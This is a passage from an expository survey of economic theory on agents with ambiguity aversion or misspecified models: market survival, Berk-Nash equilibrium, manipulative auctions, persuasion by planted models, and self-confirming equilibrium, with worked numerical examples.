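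In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) discuss a rule by Truman Bewley that would prevent this sale. Under Bewley's rule, an agent gives up what she has only for something better under every prior she considers. The trader would then demand at least 2.4 for the asset. If her current position is a sure amount, she accepts exactly the same bets under both rules.

The difference between the maxmin rule and Bewley's rule matters when offers come in sequence, because an agent who has accepted one bet no longer holds a position with a certain payoff when the next offer arrives. The maxmin agent who swapped bets on Ellsberg's urn would have paid 65 cents for her original dollar bet on "black or yellow". If all 60 unknown balls are black, the swap leaves her with a bet worth 33 cents, so she has lost 32 cents on average. Under Bewley's rule, she would refuse the swap.

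### The price of refusing

The maxmin trader also refuses some good bets. The next table gives the average true payoff per offer for a bet that wins 1 on a hit. All three traders read the same 70% accurate report.

| Amount lost on a miss | Bayesian, prior 0.5 (correct) | Bayesian, prior 0.6 | Maxmin, priors 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
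| 3.0 | 0 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 0 | −0.160 | 0 |

After a favourable report, it is worth risking up to 2.33 to win 1. The maxmin trader will risk only up to 1.56, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior will risk up to 3.5. A hostile principal would never offer the good bets that the maxmin trader refuses, so she loses nothing by being cautious. In an ordinary market, people with their own reasons to trade do offer such bets, and she misses them.

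Dow and Werlang, in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, describe the same cost in terms of prices. An uncertainty-averse agent choosing between a safe and an uncertain asset has a range of prices at which she neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short, whereas an expected-utility maximiser has only one such price. If a ticket pays 1 on a hit, the maxmin trader who has read a favourable report buys it below 0.609, sells it above 0.778, and does nothing in between.

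Such ranges could explain why people bet so rarely. Two Bayesians with different priors can always find a bet that both expect to win, and Billot and colleagues take the scarcity of betting as evidence against the Bayesian model. They prove that risk-averse maxmin agents won't bet with each other if they have at least one prior in common and their total wealth is the same in every state. With two agents, one's gain is the other's loss, so a bet can't have a positive expected payoff for both under the shared prior, and at least one refuses. If their sets of priors don't overlap, a surface separates the sets, and some bet appeals to both agents. The principal used the same kind of separation to exploit the Bayesian trader.

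### Losing wealth in a market

A trader with a wrong prior can lose money even when nobody designs bets for her. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a market that sells two tickets each round, one paying 1 in state A and the other 1 in state B. Each trader has logarithmic utility, consumes a fixed share of her wealth and divides the rest between the tickets in proportion to her beliefs. The price of each ticket is then the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities that traders assign to its state.

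Suppose A occurs half the time, one trader believes its probability is 0.5, the other believes it is 0.6, and neither ever revises this belief. If they start with equal wealth, a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs costs 0.55. The trader who believes 0.6 puts 60% of her investment into this ticket. If A occurs, she has $0.6/0.55=1.09$ per unit invested and the correct trader has 0.91. If B occurs, she has 0.89 and the correct trader has 1.11. Her wealth relative to the correct trader's is multiplied by 1.2 after A and by 0.8 after B, so after one of each it is $1.2\times0.8=0.96$ of its original value.

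On average, the logarithm of her relative wealth falls each round by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of her belief from the truth:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx0.0204$$

At this rate her relative wealth halves in about $\ln 2/0.0204\approx34$ rounds. With a belief of 0.55 this would take about 138 rounds, and with a belief of 0.7 only about 8. She could still be ahead of the correct trader by luck, with a probability of about 30% after 34 rounds and about 3% after 340.

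Blume and Easley note that each trader's share of wealth changes exactly as the probability of that trader's belief would for a Bayesian who treated the traders' beliefs as hypotheses. If no trader has the correct belief, the trader whose belief diverges least from the true probabilities ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices stay wrong.

A trader who learns loses much less, provided that she hasn't ruled out the truth. Suppose A occurs half the time, and she starts with a 10% chance that this is so and a 90% chance that A occurs 60% of the time. If both traders have logarithmic utility, the ratio of her wealth to the correct trader's changes in proportion to the ratio of the probabilities they gave in advance to the history that has occurred. Her probability for any history is at least a tenth of the correct trader's, so the ratio of their wealth never falls below a tenth of its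 starting value.

### When accurate traders win

Market selection is the idea that wealth flows to traders with accurate beliefs. It doesn't hold in every market. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, recalls Blume and Easley's 1992 result for traders with the same savings rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome eventually own everything, but if nobody does so, the richest traders may not be the best predictors. Sandroni showed that accuracy determines who survives when traders choose their own savings and have the same discount factor. A trader then vanishes, meaning her consumption goes to zero, if somebody else's predictions have a lower average divergence from the truth.

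The general result in *The Market Organism* also allows for different discount factors. If trader $i$ has discount factor $\beta_i$ and belief $q_i$, her survival index is

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-D(p\,\|\,q_i)$$

and she vanishes if any other trader has a higher one. Patience can thus make up for error. If the correct trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the trader who believes 0.6 has one of 0.98, their indices are −0.051 and −0.041. The correct trader vanishes, and the price of ticket A goes to 0.6.

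In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley prove that only beliefs and discount factors, not attitudes to risk, determine which traders survive in any Pareto-optimal allocation, one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Competitive markets reach such allocations if they are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every event. The theory also assumes that total income stays within fixed bounds and that every trader gives some probability to every possible event.

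These assumptions affect which traders survive. In a draft of *Survival with Ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) cite models of growing economies in which attitudes to risk also affect survival, and work on incomplete markets in which a trader with incorrect beliefs survives or one with correct beliefs vanishes.

Incomplete markets might even be better for traders with wrong priors. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue on welfare grounds for restricting trade when beliefs differ, for example with borrowing limits or transaction costs. In the two-ticket market, a cost of more than 10 cents per ticket would stop the traders whose probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 from betting with each other, but they would also lose any other benefit of trading.

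Underreaction offers some protection in a market too. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, compares a Bayesian with a trader who has the same information, discount factor and initial beliefs, but moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each observation. Massari proves that the underreacting trader never loses all his wealth to the Bayesian, whatever happens. For example, if both begin with equal odds on two hypotheses and $\alpha=0.2$, their beliefs alone can't reduce his relative wealth below $(1/2)^5=1/32$ of its initial value under logarithmic utility.

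An underreacting trader can also drive out a Bayesian whose model is misspecified. In Massari's example, both traders think that a state's probability is either 0.4 or 0.7, when it is 0.5. The Bayesian settles on 0.4, which has the lower divergence from the truth. The underreacting trader never settles, but his predictions stay mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. They are more accurate on average, so the Bayesian's share of wealth shrinks to zero. This happens for any $\alpha$ below 2/3. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) finds that an agent who reacts more strongly to evidence for his initial belief can also end up with better predictions than a Bayesian, as long as the bias isn't too strong.

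### Whether ambiguity-averse traders survive

Maxmin traders do badly in these markets. *Living with ambiguity* (Condie, 2008) studies them alongside expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs. Beker (2016), in lecture slides on *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, gives two conditions for a maxmin trader to survive. The true distribution must lie inside her set of priors, not at its edge, and she must be fully insured, so that her consumption is the same in every state. A trader who meets both conditions takes no risks, so her ambiguity aversion has no effect on prices in the long run.

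Suppose a maxmin trader's priors for state A run from 0.4 to 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5. Total income is higher in A than in B, so somebody has to consume more in A. If she does, her worst-case prior is 0.4, and she chooses as a Bayesian certain that the probability is 0.4 would. With logarithmic utility, she falls behind a correct trader by 0.0204 per round, as fast as a Bayesian who believes the probability is 0.6. Guerdjikova and Sciubba conclude in a draft that maxmin traders can survive only if the economy as a whole faces no persistent risk.

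But a maxmin trader who vanishes hasn't necessarily been harmed. Suppose she starts with a sure income, chooses a lifetime trading plan and follows it. The refusal argument applies to the whole plan, because she prefers it to keeping her income. If her set contains the true process, the plan gives her at least as much expected utility as the income would have, a guarantee that the Bayesian who believes 0.6 lacks. Her consumption can still go to zero in the distant future, because discounting gives that future little weight.

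Maxmin traders vanish in Condie's model, but the cause is unclear. The expected-utility traders know the true distribution and the maxmin traders don't, so the cause could be a lack of information instead of an aversion to ambiguity. In the published version of *Survival with ambiguity* (2014), Guerdjikova and Sciubba use the smooth model to separate the two. All their traders have the same information, and in the main comparison they also have correct beliefs and equal discount factors. If the distribution of incomes is drawn at random once and then stays fixed, traders gradually learn it, and the ambiguity-averse traders survive without affecting long-run prices. They also survive without affecting prices if total income never varies, because everyone can then insure fully.

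The outcome changes if the distribution keeps changing at random, so that past data never removes the ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse trader who can't fully insure gives extra weight to the distributions that are bad for her, as the investor in the stress-test example did. She therefore behaves like someone with wrong beliefs, which reduces her chances of survival. But ambiguity can also make her save more or less, as if her discount factor had changed. If her absolute ambiguity aversion stays constant or rises as she becomes better off, she doesn't save enough to offset her distorted beliefs, and she survives only if the economy has no overall risk.

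If her ambiguity aversion falls as she becomes better off, she saves more, especially when she is close to ruin. Guerdjikova and Sciubba find that this is enough for her to survive if

$$-\frac{\varphi'''}{\varphi''}\;>\;-2\,\frac{\varphi''}{\varphi'}$$

where $\varphi$ is the function that expresses her attitude to ambiguity. The left side measures how strongly ambiguity makes her save, and the right side is twice her ambiguity aversion. For the square root, the two sides at expected utility $y$ are $1.5/y$ and $1/y$, so the condition holds. When total income also varies, traders who meet it drive out the expected-utility maximisers, even though those have correct beliefs, and determine prices in the long run.

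## A seller whose wrong model fits the data

The trader's prior was wrong, but it didn't rule out the truth, so a long enough record could have corrected it. A seller with a misspecified model has no such prospect. She sets a price $p$ for a product that costs nothing to make, and on average she sells $12-p$ units. She knows that demand follows a straight line, but she is certain that she would sell 14 units at a price of zero, so the slope $b$ is the only thing she tries to learn:

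$$\text{true demand: } q=12-p+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{her model: } q=14-b\,p+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages zero. If she charges $p$ for long enough, her average sales tell her that $14-bp=12-p$, and she concludes that $b=1+2/p$. Given a slope $b$, she expects to earn $p(14-bp)$, which is greatest at $p=7/b$. At that price she expects to sell $14-7=7$ units, whatever the slope. So she can come to rest only at a price where she really does sell 7 units. That price is 5, and the slope she infers there is 1.4.

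Suppose she starts at the best price, 6, and sells 6 units. She attributes the whole gap between 14 and 6 to the price, infers a slope of $8/6\approx1.33$ and cuts the price to 5.25. At that price she sells 6.75 units, infers a slope of 1.38 and cuts the price again, to 5.07. A Bayesian would approach 5 more slowly, because she also gives weight to her older records. Once she reaches 5, sales match her forecast exactly, and more data at that price only make her more certain of the slope.

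Her profit is 35 instead of 36. Buyers' surplus, what buyers were willing to pay minus what they did pay, rises from 18 to 24.5. If she believes instead that the intercept is 10, she charges 7 and again earns 35, but buyers' surplus falls to 12.5.

| Believed intercept | Inferred slope | Price | Sales | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 12.5 |
| 12 (correct) | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
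| 13 | 1.18 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 35.75 | 21.1 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

If the seller believes the intercept is $a$, her profit is $36-(a-12)^2/4$ and buyers' surplus is $a^2/8$. Profit is nearly flat around the best price, so a small error costs the seller very little, but it changes buyers' surplus much more. Overestimating the intercept by 1 costs her 0.25 and gives buyers an extra 3.1. A buyers' association would therefore have good reason to commission a study that exaggerates the size of the market, and the seller's accounts would give her little reason to doubt it.

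### Berk's theorem and Berk-Nash equilibrium

Robert Berk's theorem of 1966 describes what happens to beliefs when the data come from a fixed source that the agent's model leaves out. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $q_\theta$ the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$, and $\Theta^*$ the set of hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$. Under standard regularity conditions, and if the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of $\Theta^*$, then with probability 1

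$$\mu_t(U)\to1\quad\text{for every open set } U \text{ that contains } \Theta^*$$

where $\mu_t$ is the posterior after $t$ observations. The agent who never saw a *b* was a simple case, with two hypotheses and a single best fit.

If several hypotheses fit equally well, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose an agent is certain that a fair coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides her odds by 3, and she swings forever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

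If the seller's noise is normal with a variance of 1, the divergence of her model at price $p$ is $\tfrac12\big((b-1)p-2\big)^2$, which is zero at $b=1+2/p$. The best-fitting slope depends on the price, and the price depends on the slope she believes in. Berk's theorem takes the source of the data as given, so it can't say where this loop ends. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, supplied the missing part. For a single agent who takes action $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$ and then observes an outcome $y$, they weight the divergence by how often she takes each action:

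$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{Q(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $Q_\theta$ is the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. The behaviour $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$ over the hypotheses such that

1. every action the agent takes maximises her expected payoff under $\mu$, and
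2. $\mu$ gives positive weight only to hypotheses that minimise $K(\sigma,\theta)$.

In a game, the two conditions apply to each player. A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs in the second. If an agent's model contains the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium, and it is also a Nash equilibrium if the data single out one distribution even for actions that nobody takes. Actions the agent never takes have no weight in $K$, so only her model constrains her beliefs about them. The seller at a price of 5 meets both conditions, but her forecast for a price of 6 is wrong by 0.4 units.

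Esponda and Pouzo also prove that if players who update by Bayes' rule and maximise their current payoff settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Once behaviour is nearly constant, the data come from a nearly constant source, so beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting hypotheses, and the behaviour must be optimal given those beliefs. The proof adds small random shocks to payoffs so that behaviour varies smoothly with beliefs. The converse is weaker. Players can reach a given equilibrium from some priors, but the proof allows them to make mistakes that shrink over time, and it requires all the best-fitting hypotheses to predict the same consequences for the actions the players take.

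Looking ahead doesn't help the seller either. She assumes an intercept of 14, so she thinks one price is enough to determine the slope and sees nothing to gain from experimenting with other prices.

The definition doesn't require a model to fit the data this well, and a wrong model doesn't always hurt the agent. In another of their examples, a worker faces a progressive tax and chooses how hard to work. If he thinks the tax is a fixed share of income, he mistakes his average rate for his marginal rate and works too hard. If he thinks the tax is a straight line with an unknown intercept, he is also wrong, but he learns the correct marginal rate at his usual income and chooses the best effort. For a numerical example of the first case, suppose the tax is a quarter of the square of income, income equals effort, and effort $x$ reduces his payoff by $x^2/2$. The best effort is 0.667, but the worker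 who confuses the two rates chooses 0.8. His payoff falls by 4%, from 0.333 to 0.32, while tax revenue rises by 44%, from 0.111 to 0.16, so the other side gains far more than the agent loses, as it did with the seller.

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) applies the same approach to agents whose actions affect their future circumstances. In one example, a job seeker doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when other jobs are scarce. She becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low, which benefits employers.

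### Prices that never settle

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a seller with a wrong model of demand may never settle on a price. Esponda and Pouzo give a version with two possible prices, 2 and 10. She sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so she should always charge 2 and earn 68 on average. Average sales follow the line $42-4p$, but she is certain that the intercept is between 33 and 40 and that sales fall by between 3 and 3.5 units each time the price rises by 1.

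If she charges 10 for a long time, she comes to believe in a line that predicts sales of 2 at that price. Every such line in her range predicts sales of at least 26.8 at a price of 2. That would bring in at least 53.6, more than the 20 she is earning, so she switches. If she then charges 2 for a long time, she comes to believe in $40-3p$, the only line in her range that predicts sales of 34 at that price. This line also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, which would bring in 100, more than the 68 she is earning, so she switches back.

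The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting line is then $40-\tfrac{10}{3}p$, which makes both prices look equally profitable, at 66.7. She expects to sell 33.3 units at a price of 2 but sells 34, and she expects 6.7 at a price of 10 but sells 2. Her average profit is 66.7, which is 1.3 less than she would earn by always charging 2.

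Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, prove that if the agent has two actions and a finite set of hypotheses in general position, the share of time it spends on each action converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. With three or more actions, the shares can fail to converge. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, computing even an approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time when there are many actions. A counterparty who wants to exploit such an agent may therefore be unable to predict its long-run behavior.

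### A contract for a worker with a wrong model

The buyers profited from the seller's error without doing anything. Li and Oikonomou study a counterparty who designs the agent's incentives, and find that the agent's error can hurt the designer. An employer can't see whether a worker makes an effort, so she pays according to the result, and payments can't be negative. Effort costs the worker 0.6. In the table, $\delta$ is a very small probability.

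| Value of the result | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | What the worker believes about no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\delta$ | 0 | $\delta$ |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0 | $0.14-\delta$ | 0.86 | $0.86-\delta$ |

If the worker had correct beliefs, the employer could pay a bonus of $0.6/\delta$ for a result of 2 and nothing otherwise. Only effort can produce that result, and the average payment of 0.6 would just cover the worker's cost, so he would make the effort. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the employer's average profit would approach $0.86-0.6=0.26$.

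The actual worker thinks he is just as likely to win this bonus if he does nothing. The employer has to reward a result of 1 instead, and the reward $w$ must satisfy

$$(0.86-0.14)\,w\ge0.6\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w\ge0.833$$

The average payment is then 0.717, and the employer keeps only 0.143. A vanishingly small error cuts her revenue by 45%, and the worker receives 0.117 more than his cost. He doesn't discover the error from the data, because he always makes the effort and his beliefs about effort are accurate.

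An error in the other direction benefits the employer. Suppose that results of 2 never occur, and that the worker thinks he can't produce a result of 1 without effort, when in fact he would do so 14% of the time. A reward of 0.698 is now enough to motivate him, and it only covers his cost, so the 0.117 goes to the employer. He would earn more by doing nothing, about $0.14\times0.698\approx0.098$, but he never tries it. Overestimating the value of effort lowers the reward a worker needs, whereas underestimating it raises that reward, much as underestimating guilt makes the judge harder to persuade.

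### Auctions that hide who made each bid

The worker in the contract was already mistaken, but *Manipulative Auction Design* (Jehiel, 2010) shows how an auctioneer can create bidders' mistakes by choosing which past data they see. Two kinds of bidder, say younger and older, tend to value the object differently. Each person bids once, knows only their own valuation, and learns about the competition from the record of earlier auctions. The auctioneer publishes all the past bids accurately but leaves out which kind of bidder made them. Bidders therefore respond as if every opponent's bid came from the same pool. Esponda and Pouzo prove that Jehiel's solution concept, analogy-based expectation equilibrium, is a case of Berk-Nash equilibrium in games of this type.

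In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, two such bidders always generate more revenue than a second-price auction would, and the object still goes to whoever values it more. A short calculation shows why. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the distributions of the two valuations, starting at zero, with average $\bar F=(F_1+F_2)/2$ and half-difference $\Delta=(F_1-F_2)/2$. Both bidders think they face an opponent drawn from $\bar F$, so both use the same bid function $\beta(v)$, and the higher valuation wins. In a second-price auction, the seller receives the lower of the two valuations, which averages

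$$\int(1-F_1)(1-F_2)\,dv=\int\big[(1-\bar F)^2-\Delta^2\big]dv$$

In the first-price auction, the seller receives $\beta$ at the higher of the two valuations, whose distribution is $F_1F_2=\bar F^2-\Delta^2$. Integrating by parts gives an average of $\int[(1-\bar F)^2+\beta'\Delta^2]\,dv$. The gain from hiding the bidders' identities is therefore

$$\int\Delta(v)^2\,\big(1+\beta'(v)\big)\,dv$$

which is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

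For example, let valuations run from 0 to 1, with $F_1=v$ for the weaker bidder and $F_2=v^2$ for the stronger. Revenue rises from 0.417 in the second-price auction to 0.430. The stronger bidder is worse off because she overestimates her competition. At a valuation of 1, she bids 0.583 and gains 0.417 on average, while a bid of 0.49 would gain her 0.433. Her average surplus over all valuations falls from 0.250 in the second-price auction to 0.213, while the weaker bidder's rises from 0.083 to 0.107.

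Jehiel also shows that an auctioneer who cares only about revenue can always earn more than the auction that Roger Myerson proved optimal in 1981 for bidders with correct beliefs would bring in. The auctioneer does this by switching between two auction formats and publishing the bids without saying which format they came from. Bidders in the model can refuse to pay once they see the price, so the auctioneer can't take the full value of the object. Jehiel concedes that these two-format designs don't clearly resemble any existing auction, but suggests that they may help explain why organisations are vague about how they decided past promotions. Jehiel and Mierendorff (2024), in *Auction design with data-driven misspecifications*, add rational bidders and find that auctions can become inefficient when bidders' information is correlated.

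### Planting a model after the data are in

A counterparty who can't change or hide the data can still offer an explanation of them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a receiver who has a prior over the states of the world and a default model of how the data arise. A persuader who has seen the data proposes another model. The receiver adopts it if, given his prior, it makes the data at least as likely as the default does. He then updates by Bayes' rule.

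In their example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor thinks that a single success rate governs all five, and before seeing the record he considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. He therefore puts the chance that the sixth start-up succeeds at $4/7$, or 57%. The entrepreneur says that she has changed, so only the last three count, which raises the figure to $4/5$, or 80%. Her model also fits the record better, giving this sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the investor's model, so he adopts hers even if his own was true.

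The receiver's prior and the fit of his default model limit how far a persuader can move him. Let $h$ be the data, $d$ the default model, $m$ the proposed model and $\mu_0(\omega)$ the prior probability of state $\omega$. Then

$$\mu(\omega\mid h,m)=\frac{\Pr(h\mid\omega,m)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\Pr(h\mid m)}\;\le\;\frac{\mu_0(\omega)}{\Pr(h\mid m)}\;\le\;\frac{\mu_0(\omega)}{\Pr(h\mid d)}$$

The first inequality holds because no likelihood exceeds 1, and the second because the receiver rejects a model that fits worse than his default. A model that fits very well can't move beliefs much, because data that were almost certain under it are weak evidence about the state.

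Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to a broker who wants an investor to buy an actively managed fund. Only 20% of funds are good, and the investor will buy if he thinks the chance that this one is good is at least 50%. By his default model, a good fund has a high return in 75% of years and a bad one in 25%. The fund had a high return last year, which has a probability of 35% under that model, so he believes the fund is good with probability $0.15/0.35=43\%$. The broker can't persuade him that a high return proves the fund is good, because the data would then have a probability of only 20%, which is a worse fit than his default model. She can raise his belief to at most $0.20/0.35=57\%$, which is enough to make him buy, by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time.

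If he gains 1 from a good fund and loses 1 on a bad one, and his default model is true, he loses an average of 0.05 for each fund he considers. He loses even though his prior was correct. A correct prior was enough to protect the judge from a prosecutor who could only design evidence.

More data can make this worse. Suppose the fund had a high return one year and a low one the next. The default model gives this sequence a probability of 18.75% for either kind of fund, so the investor stays at 20%. But $0.20/0.1875$ is more than 1, so the limit no longer restricts the broker. If the investor will consider any pattern, she can claim that good funds always have a high year followed by a low one and that bad funds never do. This model gives the data a probability of 20%, so it fits better than the default, and it makes him certain that the fund is good. A rival could defeat it by claiming that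 all funds follow this pattern, which fits perfectly and returns him to 20%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition generally pushes persuaders towards models that fit too well, which neutralise the data even when the data are informative.

In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the persuader has to speak before the data arrive but can offer several models at once. The receiver then adopts whichever fits best. This would allow the prosecutor to convict every defendant. Suppose the judge's prior is 0.3, she has no model of her own, and an investigation will either find a trace at the scene or not. He offers two stories:

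- Guilty people always leave a trace, and so do 3/7 of innocent people.
- Guilty people never leave a trace, and 3/7 of innocent people don't either.

A trace has probability 0.6 under the first story and 0.4 under the second, so she adopts the first if there is a trace. If there is none, the probabilities are reversed and she adopts the second. Either way her posterior is 0.5 and she convicts. Her posteriors no longer average to her prior, because she chooses the model after seeing the evidence. If 30% of defendants are guilty, her accuracy is 30%, 40 points below her default.

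Both papers assume that receivers can't think up their own models and don't allow for the persuader's freedom to tailor a model to the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold if receivers are more sceptical of biased experts or average over the models they hear. The adoption rule also has some experimental support. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, cite work by Aina and Schneider in which many subjects relied only on the best-fitting model.

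### Planting a cause

Burkovskaya and Starkov consider a more demanding receiver, who sees the joint distribution of all the variables she knows about and accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative. A persuader can still mislead her by choosing which variables to mention. In their example, people with MBA degrees earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead to both. A business school draws an employee's attention to work experience. Experience is unrelated to having an MBA in the whole population, but the two are related among people with the same earnings. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experience would be related to MBAs in the whole population too, because experience raises earnings. The only remaining explanation using these three variables is that MBAs raise earnings.

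Her model wrongly assumes that no unmentioned variable affects both the degree and earnings. Her reasoning would be valid if that were true. Her employer can't correct the error by telling her about ability alone, because social skills also affect both. He would have to disclose every common cause. Disclosing one or two well-chosen variables can be enough to convince the receiver of a causal link, whether or not it is real, but removing a false one may require disclosing many. The persuader can't, however, convince this receiver that a real causal effect runs in the opposite direction.

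### When agents abandon a model

The agents described so far changed models only when somebody offered them a new one. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, studies receivers who keep an alternative model in mind and switch to it when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold. The Bayes factor is the probability of the record under the alternative divided by its probability under the current model.

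Ko's main example is a seller who uses a quality test to persuade a succession of buyers. In this example, which uses the numbers from the original judge example, 30% of products are good, and the test passes all of these and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers know these figures but suspect that the test may be worthless and pass 60% of products at random. They buy only after a pass. Each bad purchase multiplies the Bayes factor in favor of the worthless test by $0.42/0.30=1.4$, and each good one multiplies it by $0.18/0.30=0.6$. If the threshold is 2, three bad purchases at the start are enough to make buyers give up on the test and stop buying. Because only buying reveals quality, they never see the evidence that would restore their trust.

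These buyers' model is true, but the chance that they ever abandon it is between 36% and 50%, because the Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 at every stage and is between 2 and 2.8 when it crosses the threshold. The seller could avoid this risk by passing only good products, since every purchase would then count in the test's favour, but sales would fall from 60% of products to 30%. Ko shows that a patient seller prefers this full disclosure if buyers switch easily enough. If every action reveals the state, receivers almost surely end up with the true model.

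The same rule applies to the two sellers with wrong models of demand. Suppose each considers the true demand line as an alternative, faces noise with variance 1, and switches at a Bayes factor of 20. The seller who alternates between 2 and 10 forecasts so poorly that the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows by about 0.52 per period, so she would abandon her model after about six periods.

The seller who charges 5 can't detect her error from her sales. Her model and the true demand line both predict sales of 7 at that price, so new observations leave the Bayes factor unchanged. If she considered a whole set of possible intercepts, each would fit equally well with a suitable slope, and ambiguity aversion could then keep her at the familiar price. She can learn which line is right only by changing her price. At a price of 6, her model predicts sales of 5.6 and the true line predicts 6, so she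 would need about 37 periods to reach a Bayes factor of 20. She would expect to earn 1.4 less per period than at a price of 5, although she would actually earn 1 more. A change in her costs or a new sales tax could force her to try another price, so a counterparty who benefits from her error would want to keep her circumstances as stable as possible.

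## A player who never tries the better game

The seller who charged 5 could have discovered her mistake by trying another price, but her wrong model gave her no reason to. A player who has ruled nothing out can get stuck similarly if she dislikes unknown odds. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a zero-sum game, where one side pays whatever the other side wins.

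In each round, a player either takes a sure payment or plays one of two matching games. In a matching game, she and her opponent each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and she does better if the choices match. The sure payment is 1.2 here, but it can be anything between 1 and 1.5.

| Choice | Payoff if the choices match | Payoff if they differ | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
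| Outside option | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Low-stakes game | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| High-stakes game | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Players and opponents come from large populations and meet at random, so nobody can influence the people they will meet later. After each round the player sees only her own payoff, so she learns how opponents behave in the game she plays but not in the one she avoids.

A self-confirming equilibrium is a steady state of such a process. Let $\sigma^*$ be the true distribution of opponents' behaviour, and let $\hat\Sigma(s^*,\sigma^*)$ be the set of distributions that would produce the same long-run observations for someone who plays $s^*$. In equilibrium, for every strategy $s^*$ in use, there is a belief $\mu$ that puts weight only on distributions in this set and satisfies

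$$V(s^*,\mu)\ge V(s,\mu)\quad\text{for every alternative } s$$

Here $V$ is the strategy's value under the smooth model, and $\varphi$ represents the player's attitude to ambiguity. Applying $\varphi^{-1}$ converts the model's score back into units of payoff. A Nash equilibrium also requires the belief to be correct.

### Why a Bayesian plays for high stakes

Suppose a Bayesian thinks her opponent will choose heads in the high-stakes game with probability $m$. Heads is then worth $4m$ to her and tails $4(1-m)$, so the better of the two is worth at least 2. By the same reasoning, the low-stakes game is worth at least 1.5. She will therefore never take the outside option.

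She can't stay in the low-stakes game forever either. If some players kept playing it, they would learn how often opponents choose heads there, and the opponents would learn the same about them. Both frequencies would have to be one half, because if most opponents chose heads, every player would choose heads too, and the opponents would switch to tails. A player would then know that the low-stakes game was worth exactly 1.5 while still valuing the high-stakes game at 2 or more, so she would leave for the high-stakes game. There, both frequencies also become one half and she averages 2. She has no reason to go back, because the low-stakes game never gives more than 2.

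A Bayesian doesn't have this protection in every game. If she could bet only on heads in the high-stakes game and wrongly thought that 20% of opponents chose heads, she would value the game at 0.8 and never try it, even if it was really worth 2.

### How ambiguity aversion holds the player back

Now suppose an ambiguity-averse player has settled in the low-stakes game. She thinks it equally likely that all opponents would choose heads in the high-stakes game and that all would choose tails. Nothing she has seen contradicts this. If $\varphi$ is the square root, she values a bet on either side at

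$$\big(\tfrac12\sqrt4+\tfrac12\sqrt0\big)^2=1$$

This is less than the 1.5 she is used to, so she doesn't switch. A Bayesian with the same belief would value the bet at 2 and switch.

The player's belief matters as much as her attitude. If she thought the share of opponents choosing heads was either 10% or 90%, she would value the high-stakes game at 1.6 and try it. With the square root and two equally likely shares that add up to 100%, she stays away only if the lower share is below 6.7%. In *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Pozzi separates the effect of perceived ambiguity from that of ambiguity aversion and finds that players who come to consider more extreme possibilities are more likely to stick with what they know, even if their aversion is mild. Pozzi applies this to markets that shut down because of chronic worker shortages or underinvestment.

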